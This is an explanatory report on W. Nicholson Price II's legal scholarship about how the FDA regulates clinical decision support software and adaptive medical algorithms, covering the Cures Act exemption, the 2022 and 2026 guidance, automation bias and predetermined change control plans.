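# W. Nicholson Price II on FDA regulation of clinical decision support and adaptive algorithms

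## What does FDA regulate in medical software, and why does Price think algorithms strain the system?

W. Nicholson Price II is a law professor at the University of Michigan with a doctorate in biological sciences. Since the mid-2010s he has written about how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell, should oversee the algorithms that guide medical care. *Black-Box Medicine* (2015) introduced legal scholars to medical algorithms that nobody can fully explain. Price turned to FDA in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) and was still writing about the agency in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026).

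Price writes about algorithms that perform tasks such as diagnosing melanoma from a photograph or calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight, sex and genes. Only some of this software needs FDA's permission before sale. The first question is whether the software is a "medical device."

### When software is a device

FDA has authority over software only if the software is a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant" or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The definition excludes drugs by requiring that a device not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism.

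Every noun in that list suggests a physical object, and Price took seriously the objection that the list excludes pure software. He thought "contrivance" was ambiguous enough that courts would defer to FDA's reading, under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. His other argument, which has held up better, rests on the 21st Century Cures Act. Congress passed the act in December 2016 and removed certain software functions from the definition of a device. These included some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations to help them decide on care. Price reasoned that Congress would not have needed to exclude some software unless other software counted as a device. He conceded that this inference falls short of proof.

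In practice, whether FDA regulates a piece of software as a medical device depends mostly on its intended use. FDA infers that use from evidence such as the product itself, the manufacturer's claims and marketing, and the way consumers use the product. In 2010, for example, the agency warned the genetic-testing company Knome that one of its programs was a diagnostic device. The program turned results from an outside laboratory into a report on a particular patient, and FDA based its conclusion on that intended use alone. Price knew of no court that had ruled on such a determination. He also saw a weakness in FDA's authority, because the agency has long held that it does not regulate the practice of medicine, and an algorithm that directs a patient's care starts to look somewhat like medical practice.

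### Risk classes and routes to market

A device's risk class determines how much evidence FDA requires before sale. Makers of low-risk (Class I) devices mostly have to register with the agency, list the product and report adverse events. Moderate-risk devices are Class II, and high-risk devices are Class III.

The usual route for Class II devices is 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. FDA's scrutiny ranges from a quick look at a short filing to a thorough review of thousands of pages. In January 2017 the agency used this route to clear a machine-learning program that calculates the volume of the heart's ventricles from images. The program did not diagnose patients or recommend treatment.

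Equivalence is a comparison with one earlier product, and after a chain of such comparisons, a new device can differ greatly from the first. Price cites an example from work by Urs Muehlematter and colleagues, in which an AI system for finding abnormal breast tissue on MRI scans served as the predicate for one that finds abnormal brain tissue on CT scans.

A device with no suitable predicate goes into Class III by default, even if its risk is modest. Through the De Novo route, the manufacturer can ask FDA to put a new type of device in a lower class. PolicyRisk, in *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, describes one such case, software that helps radiologists find and assess suspicious areas on a scan. FDA placed this type of software in Class II, subject to "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. Later manufacturers can use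 the first product as a predicate and go through 510(k).

Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which typically involves clinical trials and extensive evidence of safety and effectiveness. Software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms used to need this approval, but FDA later moved it into Class II, along with programs that look for lung nodules and tooth decay on x-rays, as Ridley reported in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

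Companies have pushed for even less regulation. An October 2025 petition asked FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) requirements under certain conditions. FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency published a further Federal Register notice on the exemption that September.

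### Guidance and enforcement discretion

Much of FDA's software policy lies outside the statute and regulations. When Price surveyed the field in 2017, the agency had issued few regulations specifically for software and had worked instead through individual cases and dozens of guidance documents. Guidance states FDA's current thinking and is not legally binding on the agency or companies. Companies tend to follow it anyway because it is the best available forecast of what FDA will do.

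Enforcement discretion is FDA's choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply to a product. Price's main example is the laboratory-developed test, a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. FDA gained authority over these tests in 1976 but chose not to enforce its requirements because it considered them simple and local. The tests later became more complex and began to serve patients far from the laboratory. Myriad Genetics received blood and cheek-cell samples from across the country at one laboratory in Utah, looked for mutations that predict breast and ovarian cancer, and interpreted them with its own algorithms and database. Because the work happened in one place, the test still qualified for enforcement discretion, and a business worth many millions of dollars a year operated without FDA review.

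### How many devices

FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. According to Price, the list had more than 1,350 entries on January 13, 2026. The agency updated it on September 4, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614. Radiology has the most devices, and FDA authorized most of the devices on the list through the 510(k) pathway. Mesko found none that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

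The count is a poor measure of how much AI hospitals use. FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive, and it covers only products the agency has authorized. It omits software that Congress took out of the device definition and products marketed without authorization under FDA's enforcement discretion.

### Opacity, and the secrecy on top of it

Price defined black-box medicine in 2015 as "the use of opaque computational models to make decisions related to health care". He calls an algorithm a black box if its workings are too complex to understand or cannot be seen at all. One of his examples used data on 5,000 genes to distinguish two kinds of lung tumor that respond best to different therapies. It was very accurate, but there is no short explanation of why it classifies a given tumor as one kind or the other, at least none that a doctor could check against her knowledge of biology.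 In other cases, because of the machine-learning method used, even the programmers cannot tell which factors produced the answer.

Price distinguishes this kind of opacity, which comes from how developers build the algorithm, from deliberate concealment. The developer of a true black box cannot explain it even if the company is willing to disclose everything it knows.

Opacity may trouble a regulator more in algorithms than in drugs. Doctors prescribe plenty of drugs without fully understanding how they work, as Price acknowledged in a footnote, but they can usually rely on clinical trials. He argued that many black-box algorithms will never have trials, partly because an algorithm may tailor its advice to groups of patients too small to fill one, and partly because trials are slow and expensive, while these algorithms are appealing because they are quick and cheap to develop. Without trials,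 opacity seems a much bigger problem to medical buyers.

A hospital that doesn't understand an algorithm's mechanism could also judge it by how the developer built it, what data trained it and how well it did in validation tests of its accuracy. Price complains that developers often keep this information secret to protect their competitive position. Some have bound hospitals to nondisclosure agreements, so a hospital that discovers a weakness cannot warn others. By contrast, FDA's process makes much information about drug trials public, and specialists digest it into practice guidelines that a busy doctor can use.

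Developers have a strong incentive to keep their algorithms secret. Patents require full and precise disclosure, which a black-box developer may be unable to give, and the Supreme Court has narrowed the availability of patents for diagnostic methods. That leaves trade secrecy, which makes the algorithms what economists call credence goods, products whose quality buyers have to take on trust.

More recent evidence suggests the information is still limited. Price cites a study by Daniel Windecker and colleagues of all 903 AI devices on FDA's list in August 2024, which found that performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third of the devices and by age for under a quarter. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only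 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

Lunde's figures need some care because they leave out unpublished tests that manufacturers submitted to FDA, and because nobody would expect a mortality trial for a program that only measures a heart chamber. But as Price pointed out, unpublished tests don't help a hospital choose between two products.

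### A moving target

The other difficulty is that the product can change after FDA has reviewed it. Price gives a toy example of a medical algorithm that also shows the difference between the two kinds. Someone sorts a set of patients into ten groups by blood pressure and records what fraction of each group had heart failure within a year. A clinician can then use the resulting table to predict a new patient's risk by measuring the patient's blood pressure and finding the matching row.

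If the table stays as it is, the algorithm is locked, meaning it gives the same output for the same input until its developer releases a new version. If the software instead recalculates the fractions every time another patient's outcome comes in, the algorithm is adaptive, meaning it changes its own parameters from new data while in use. Price calls such a product "a moving target". Two patients with identical blood pressure could get different risk estimates a month apart, and the second estimate would come from a table that no one at FDA had seen.

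Price thought that algorithms sometimes should change. Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to decide which patients to discharge when beds run short, and one factor it weighs turns out to reflect a quirk of the patients in the original data. The algorithm ought to drop that factor. Price warned that under the standard device process, dropping it might require new clinical trials, extensive filings and possibly a whole new review. That process, designed for products that stay the same, would then keep a worse algorithm in use.

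The two difficulties, opacity and change, also compound each other. Price expected black-box algorithms to be especially likely to evolve, and a reviewer who cannot understand how the original algorithm works will have just as much trouble understanding a change to it.

According to Price, FDA had authorized no adaptive systems as of early 2026. Manufacturers update locked algorithms by making a new submission or, more recently, by using a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it specifies without a new submission. Even a locked algorithm can become less accurate. When the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients in 2020, systems for predicting sepsis became much less accurate although their code had not changed.

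### Too rigid and too loose

In 2017, Price argued that FDA risked regulating medical software too rigidly in some areas and too loosely in others. He saw too much rigidity in a 2014 proposal to end enforcement discretion for most laboratory-developed tests. FDA had listed "non-transparent algorithms" among the features that made such tests risky, and Price expected many black-box algorithms to end up in Class III, which requires premarket approval. He thought this confused opacity with danger, since an opaque algorithm that predicts baldness is not dangerous. He saw the opposite problem in mobile health, where FDA had left many apps largely unregulated. Researchers had found that two-thirds of apps for calculating insulin doses risked giving a wrong dose. Price wanted FDA to require less before sale in most cases and ensure that more people monitored the software afterwards.

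Price acknowledged that black-box medicine was too new to have produced regulatory failures of its own, so he drew his evidence from related products such as insulin calculators and faulty laboratory tests. The part of his forecast about rigid regulation has mostly not come true for the devices on FDA's list of authorized devices. The agency postponed its laboratory-test plan in late 2016, and 510(k) became the normal route for medical AI. The list doesn't include products whose developers gave up, however, so some of the chilling effect he feared may not show up there. By 2026 Price was describing FDA's initial review of medical AI as "not particularly searching" and its oversight of errors in real-world use as "quite minimal".

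## Does the Cures Act exempt algorithms whose reasoning cannot be checked?

FDA can review software only if it counts as a device, and the Cures Act took some clinical decision support out of that category. Whether this exclusion covers black-box algorithms depends mainly on one clause, which Price called "a confusing circumlocution".

### The four criteria

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria, which in plain words are:

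1. The developer does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. The developer intends it to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
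4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Criterion 1 alone keeps much of medical AI under FDA regulation. An algorithm that analyzes a CT scan is a device even if its developer clearly explains how it works. Software that advises patients rather than professionals fails criterion 3.

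A footnote in FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists three other limits Congress placed on the exemption. Even if software satisfies all four criteria, it remains a device if it is risky enough to meet the statutory test for Class III or if it is used in the manufacture and transfusion of blood and blood components to help prevent disease. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also return other exempt software to FDA regulation, after notice and public comment, if the Secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

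The Cures Act also excluded other software, such as wellness apps and electronic health records. Evans and Ossorio, in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), cite commentators who found the wellness exclusion non-controversial and thought the exclusions for health records and data transfer merely wrote existing FDA policy into law. People have argued far more about decision support, and for opaque algorithms they disagree about criterion 4, on independent review.

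### What counts as the "basis"

The Cures Act exempts software that makes recommendations only if clinicians can independently review the basis for them. Price argued in 2017 that black-box algorithms, by definition, do not allow such a review, so they do not appear to qualify for the exemption and FDA probably has authority over them. The "probably" is needed because an algorithm that does not qualify for the exemption must still meet the definition of a device. Many algorithms meet it because their developers say they are for diagnosing or treating disease.

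In draft guidelines from 2017, the CDS Coalition, an industry group, advised developers of machine-learning software to tell physicians how they had validated it, what databases they had used, and what limitations machine learning has. The coalition thought these disclosures would satisfy the independent-review criterion and keep the software outside FDA regulation. Price cited the guidelines in a footnote as a contrary view but did not respond to them.

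Price and the coalition disagree about the word "basis". Price takes it to mean something like the reasoning behind a recommendation, and a black box has no reasoning that a doctor can follow. For the coalition, it can mean the evidence that the software works. The coalition's reading has some merit, since doctors who trust a drug because of its trials are also relying on evidence that it works, and nobody thinks they have stopped using their own judgment.

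But the clause refers to the basis for the software's recommendations and to a decision about "an individual patient", while validation results describe performance across many patients. A doctor may know that the algorithm that sorts lung tumors using data on 5,000 genes was right 95 times in 100 during testing. That is a good reason to trust it, but the doctor still has no way to tell whether it is right about a particular patient. If the doctor has little else to go on, following the algorithm looks a lot like relying primarily on it. Price's reading seems to fit the wording better.

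### What the end of Chevron changes

Price's other argument for FDA's authority over software was based on the word "contrivance" in the device definition. It relied on Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

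Deference matters little to the basic question of whether software can be a device, because the inference Price drew from the Cures Act does not depend on it. The device definition, as Price quotes it in 2026, also supports that inference, because it now ends by excluding certain software functions under section 520(o). Price also noted in 2017 that FDA can often regulate an algorithm as an accessory to a physical device such as a patient monitor.

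The end of Chevron matters more for the four criteria. FDA has read conditions into them that Congress did not spell out. For instance, the statute doesn't mention urgency, but FDA treats the urgency of a decision as a reason to deny the exemption. If a company challenged this, the judge would now interpret the statute independently. The change is limited, though, because courts had generally reserved Chevron deference for rules with the force of law, and FDA's position on decision support is in guidance.

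### From the first draft to the 2022 guidance

FDA published its first draft guidance on the exemption in December 2017. After industry criticism, it issued a new, more risk-based draft in September 2019, according to MedTech Dive. Under that draft, software whose basis a clinician could not review would have remained a device. But FDA would have used its enforcement discretion to leave such software largely unregulated if it only informed care for a non-serious condition.

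Whether software counts as a device can matter even when FDA is lenient. In *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, Evans and Pasquale point out that FDA-regulated software seems to have the legal status of a medical product, which can affect whether injured patients can bring product liability claims over it.

Price called the final guidance of September 2022 "significantly changed". FDA dropped the risk-based scheme and read the exemption narrowly. Software failed criterion 3 if it gave one specific answer, gave a risk score for a particular condition, or was meant for time-critical decisions. TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools* reported that FDA's examples of devices included tools to predict sepsis, identify patient deterioration, forecast hospitalization for heart failure and flag patients who might be addicted to opioids.

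The CDS Coalition petitioned FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that the agency had gone beyond the statute. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, made a similar complaint two years later; Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, reported his view that FDA's approach to AI tools in electronic medical records "could be at odds" with what Congress intended. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, on AEI's site, Gottlieb warned that the policy could keep hospitals from building such tools into patient records, where they could combine complex data streams and produce new clinical insights.

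The critics had a good point about single answers, because criterion 3 covers "recommendations" and does not require software to offer several at once. Their case is weaker for opaque algorithms, because Congress itself wrote the independent-review criterion, and doctors will struggle to review the basis of a tool that finds new insights in several complex streams of data.

### What changed in January 2026

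FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. The software is still a device, because FDA still says that a specific output fails criterion 3.

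In FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for the Cures Act exemption. It cannot qualify if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or also uses genetic data with no established relevance. Software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays can also qualify, unless it analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

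FDA also accepts treatment plans in some cases, if a professional reviews and finalizes them. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* called this a potentially significant shift from the 2022 guidance, which had ruled them out.

FDA also made smaller changes. In 2022 it had tied "medical information about a patient" to what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now also accepts less commonly discussed information if well-understood sources support its relevance. FDA moved its objection to urgent decisions from criterion 3 to the independent-review criterion, reasoning that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation in such cases. It also removed the opioid example from its list of devices, but that does not establish that such software is exempt.

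The revised guidance left much unchanged. Software that analyzes images or continuous signals is still a device, and so is software that advises patients or sounds an alarm for a life-threatening condition. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift, and *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) called the updates incremental. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) said instead that FDA had relaxed key device requirements. Each description fits part of the market, because companies selling long-term risk calculators gained a lot while those selling sepsis alarms gained almost nothing.

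### Where this leaves black boxes

The new leniency does not extend to software that fails the independent-review criterion, so it does not directly help opaque algorithms. But FDA has never adopted Price's view that black boxes fail that criterion by definition. In its guidance, FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer may use and asks for a plain-language description of the method, the data and the validation results, however complex the software is. This part of the guidance resembles what the CDS Coalition proposed in 2017.

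FDA also asks for more than the coalition did. One of its examples is a program that uses a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, to list options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides summary performance figures. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. FDA still considers the program a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed what information the program uses, given details showing that the development and validation datasets were independent, or told the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendations.

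Better labeling would fix most of this. Disclosing the key variables is harder for a true black box, because its developer may not know them. On FDA's reading, such an algorithm therefore probably remains a device, as Price argued. A model might qualify for the exemption if its developer can identify the main variables behind each result, even if nobody can follow the whole calculation. FDA's guidance does not specify how good that explanation must be, and it allows developers to satisfy the criterion in other ways.

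Software can also fail to qualify for the exemption because its developer keeps information secret. In another example, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies remains a device partly because the developer does not give clinicians the full study reports.

### One model under both versions

Suppose a hospital uses a model that reads each patient's electronic record every hour, including heart rate, blood oxygen, laboratory results and diagnoses. It calculates the risk that the patient will deteriorate and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. The developer cannot say what produced any particular risk score.

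Under the 2022 guidance, this model failed every criterion. FDA treated repeated readings as a pattern, so the model failed criteria 1 and 2. It failed criterion 3 because its score was a specific output for an urgent decision, and criterion 4 because nobody could review the basis for the score. The 2026 guidance includes an almost identical example, software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration. FDA still classifies that software as a device, and would do so even if its reasoning were perfectly transparent.

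If the developer removes the hourly readings and uses only laboratory results, diagnoses and vital signs from ordinary appointments, the model can meet criteria 1 and 2, because FDA generally doesn't consider such occasional measurements a pattern. The model is still a device if it warns of an emergency such as sepsis.

The result changes only if the developer also removes the urgency. Suppose the model now estimates the risk of deterioration over the next 90 days to help a clinic plan follow-up visits. In 2022 the risk score alone would have made it a device, even if its basis could be reviewed. In 2026 FDA would probably choose not to regulate a transparent version, as it does with software that estimates 90-day mortality after a lung transplant from patient characteristics and published evidence. An opaque version would still be a device that FDA intends to regulate.

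Price's 2017 argument therefore makes little difference to hospital alarms, which are excluded from the exemption for other reasons. It matters for software that supports less urgent decisions, and more so since 2026, because FDA has relaxed one of the other rules that used to subject this software to regulation.

### The exemption as a design standard

In *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that guidance on what FDA does not regulate has become a "quasi-standard" for how clinicians and AI should interact. To explain which software is exempt, FDA had to describe in some detail how a clinician would use it. A developer who wants its software to stay exempt has a reason to match that description, for example by offering a list of options, explaining the evidence in plain language and leaving the final decision to the clinician.

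Companies arrange their products around FDA's boundaries. Price noted in 2017 that the vast majority of diagnostic tests developed over the previous four decades were laboratory-developed tests, the category FDA had chosen not to regulate. But a design that satisfies the guidance may not be good for patients. If a list of options is exempt and a single answer is not, a developer may be tempted to add alternatives that no sensible doctor would choose. The 2026 policy on single recommendations reduces that temptation. This is an inference from Price's argument, not a point he has made about the 2026 revision. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* cites the revision only in a footnote, as "revising again the agency's thinking", and does not assess it.

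### Can clinicians do the checking?

The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review recommendations will catch the bad ones. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) cites a growing body of empirical research to argue that clinicians are poorly prepared to do this. One finding he relies on, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), is that clinicians often fail to spot flawed or biased models even with tools meant to explain the model's output. If so, giving clinicians the basis for a recommendation may satisfy the statute's independent-review criterion without making patients much safer.

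Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Price's 2017 article cited a 1999 study of this bias by Linda Skitka and colleagues, and added that deferring to the machine is more understandable when the algorithm is opaque. FDA also takes the problem seriously, although the source it cites is a 2004 aerospace conference paper rather than a study of doctors.

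FDA considers automation bias worse in emergencies, so it denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions. For other software, it expects clinicians to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. Price doubts that they do. He told Michigan Law that double-checking takes time many clinicians "just don't have", and that many doctors trained before medical schools taught students to look for algorithmic errors.

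Often there is no suitable clinician. Price gives the example of a tool for work that otherwise requires an ophthalmologist. It could help patients who have no ophthalmologist nearby, but not if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer.

There is still a good case for having clinicians check an algorithm's answers. They may know things about the patient that are not in the record, and they are present when an algorithm fails in a new setting. One study Price cites found that a model for detecting pneumonia on x-rays worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. Central review can miss that kind of failure, but a doctor at another hospital might notice that the answers do not fit the patients.

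Clinicians also have a legal reason to be careful. In a 2019 article covered by MedTech Dive, law professors from Michigan and Harvard warned that doctors could be liable if they gave nonstandard care on an AI system's advice and the patient was injured. They worried that this risk would lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already thought, but the risk does discourage automation bias.

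Doctors can most plausibly check software that matches a patient's record to a published guideline, because they can open the guideline and compare. Checking an opaque model is much less plausible. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, describes clinicians as the "final filter" for AI output, often with little insight into how the system reached its conclusion. There is evidence that clinicians often miss errors, but only a direct comparison could show whether patients would do better with the algorithm alone.

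Price would keep clinician oversight in some settings, where he wants hospitals and regulators to define what clinicians should check, train them to do it and monitor how the clinician and the AI perform together. In the longer run, he wants developers to test some systems with minimal clinician oversight, so that places without specialists can use them. Experts would then audit random samples of the systems' output. He urges FDA to ask for such evidence when developers seek approval. Developers of exempt software never seek approval, so this request would not reach the products that depend most on the clinician's check.

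## Can a predetermined change control plan handle algorithms that keep learning?

In 2017 Price worried that FDA's process would discourage developers from correcting their own algorithms, such as the hospital discharge algorithm that weighs an irrelevant factor. Most medical AI has gone through 510(k) clearance, so updates are usually less burdensome for manufacturers than he feared. But an update can still require a new submission, a process poorly suited to software that changes every week.

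### Updating a cleared device

The manufacturer of a cleared device must first decide whether a change needs FDA review. Under the agency's guidance on software changes, a change may need review if it creates or alters a risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects the device's clinical function or performance. For smaller changes, the manufacturer records what it did and why in its own files. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, FDA expected many AI updates to need review because they involve retraining a model on new data or redesigning it.

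In the new 510(k), the manufacturer compares the updated version with the one already on the market. Price points out that this kind of equivalence is not transitive. If version B is equivalent to A, and C is equivalent to B, it doesn't follow that C is equivalent to A.

Small losses can add up when each update is compared only with the version it replaces. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90 of every 100 patients who have a disease, and a reviewer accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than 3 percentage points. An update with a sensitivity of 88% passes. A second update with a sensitivity of 86% also passes because it is only 2 points worse than the first. But it is 4 points worse than the original program and would have failed a direct comparison with it. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the program now misses 140 instead of 100.

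Price calls this by its established name, "predicate creep". In his most striking case, the brain CT system had a breast MRI system as its predicate. Those were two different products, and he sets such cases aside when he discusses updates to a single system. Manufacturers normally update software to improve it, so a steady fall in overall accuracy is probably uncommon. Creep seems more likely in a small group of patients whose results barely affect the average.

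### From a discussion paper to a statute

In the 2019 paper, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to avoid repeated submissions. A manufacturer could describe future changes when it first submitted a device, an approach FDA had already tried with certain genetic sequencing tests. The plan would set out what the algorithm might become, which FDA described as a "region of potential changes" around the original device, and how the manufacturer would make and test each change. The manufacturer could then make any change within the plan and would only have to document it.

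FDA designed the proposal with adaptive algorithms in mind and would let a plan cover a fairly wide range of changes. Under a plan, a manufacturer might turn software that identifies early signs of a disease into an aid to definitive diagnosis of the same disease, or extend its software to a new group of patients. But it could not use a plan to turn software that tracks the healing of scars into a test for melanoma, because an error would then be far more dangerous.

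FDA warned that it might need new authority from Congress to carry out the proposal fully. It began authorizing plans before it got that authority, as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress provided a clear legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, which added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all devices, including those without software. A manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with the authorized plan and the device remains safe and effective.

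FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. It reissued the final guidance under the same title in August 2025.

### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, explained them in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (2024), two weeks before the final guidance, which kept the same structure.

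The first part describes the planned modifications. Each has to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. The manufacturer states whether it will make the change manually or the software will make it automatically, and whether the change will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.

The second part is the modification protocol, in which the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model and keep the test data separate from the training data. The protocol also sets the performance targets that a new version must meet before release and describes how the manufacturer will tell users about the change.

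In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, then of all the modifications together. Paulsen said that the manufacturer should compare each modified version with the device before any modifications. This offers some protection against predicate creep. In the invented example, the manufacturer would have to compare the version with 86% sensitivity to the original, which had 90%, rather than to the intermediate version, which would make the loss look smaller.

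Another rule stops creep from spreading to other products. A competitor that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Otherwise a new device could gain clearance by matching a version that FDA had never reviewed.

The main limit on a plan is the device's intended use. Price gives one of FDA's examples, a system that helps clinicians characterize skin lesions from photographs. A plan could let the manufacturer add other smartphone cameras that meet its specifications, after testing that the system still works with them, but not sell a version for patients, because FDA authorized the system for clinicians. This limit is stricter than the 2019 proposal, which allowed some changes to intended use.

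A PCCP could solve the problem in Price's discharge example if the authorized plan covered retraining the model and removing factors that no longer improved its predictions. The developer could then drop the irrelevant factor after running the agreed tests, without having to know in advance which factor it would be. Without such a provision, the developer would have to decide whether the change required a new submission.

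### Few devices have one

Most manufacturers have not used this option. Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

The figure is low partly because the study period began almost two years before the final guidance. Some manufacturers may also have planned no changes large enough to need FDA review. Dabek and colleagues still called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspected unidentified barriers. Lack of regulatory experience does not seem to be the main barrier, because they found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with varying levels of experience.

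The researchers also checked what the public could learn about the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, and an impact assessment for 72%. The missing parts may exist in confidential submissions. For about a quarter of the plans, they found no description of how the manufacturer would notify users of a change. Among the rest, the most common method was to revise the labeling or instructions, which a clinician who already knows the software may never reread. Only a third of these plans included a notice in the software itself.

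### Could a plan cover an adaptive algorithm?

Under most predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), a person can still retrain the model, test the new version and release it, and the software stays locked between releases. Price wrote in 2026 that PCCPs could also "theoretically include adaptive updates (though not yet)".

Price cites an agency web page from March 2025 for his statement that FDA had authorized no adaptive system, but the statement probably still holds. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), published in June, mentioned no authorized adaptive devices, although it did not address the question directly. In August, the website Yesil Science reported a possible exception under the headline *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026). According to the site, regulators were letting medical AI evolve without making developers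 restart the process. That describes an ordinary PCCP equally well, so the headline is weak evidence that the software changes itself.

According to Paulsen, FDA would probably consider how specific the planned changes could be, what limits the plan set on automatic updates, and how the manufacturer would monitor performance at different sites. It would also consider how users would learn about automatic changes and about any failure to work as planned.

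Price's toy algorithm, the table that predicts heart failure from blood pressure, can illustrate such a plan. Suppose the developer wants the software to recalculate the table every month. The developer could promise that no group's estimated risk will move more than two percentage points from the authorized figure, and that the software will reject any new table that predicts less accurately than the original on a separate set of patients. FDA would then authorize a procedure for updating the table and a range of possible tables.

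Even this simple plan can miss a loss of accuracy. The table predicts heart failure within a year, so the developer must wait a year to learn whether this month's predictions were right. If the patients change in the meantime, the software could pass every monthly test on old data while becoming less accurate for current patients. With a complex model, the developer may not be able to tell from a limit on the parameters how much the model's advice will change, so the developer would need to set limits on the output and on accuracy for different groups of patients.

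### Language models that change without retraining

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, make the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms harder to apply. Price notes that they are in one sense more fixed than most software, because training a new flagship model takes many months and costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. But an LLM's answers can change within a single conversation. A user could upload several labeled images and tell the model to treat them as the gold standard, and the model would take them into account when labeling the next one.

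Hospitals can similarly change an LLM's answers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. If a hospital replaces an old treatment protocol in the document collection with a new one, the model may give different advice the next day even though nobody has retrained it.

Whether such a system is locked depends on what counts as its input. If the input is everything the model receives, including the retrieved documents, the model has not changed. But the system looks adaptive to a doctor who types the same question on Monday and Tuesday and gets different answers. A plan that covered only retraining would miss this kind of change, so a manufacturer would also need to specify which documents the system may use, who may replace them and what tests must follow. This extends Price's argument, and he does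 not propose such a plan himself.

Price also considers a more ambitious system, a hospital LLM that takes in new patient data and adjusts its advice every day. He finds this enticing but calls it "almost certainly a bad idea". Nobody would have validated each day's changes, and the model is too opaque for anyone to predict their effects. It might also overfit, treating chance patterns in recent data as real ones. A run of unusual patients or a recording error could then change the advice for everyone else. Price doubts that clinicians would reliably catch the resulting mistakes.

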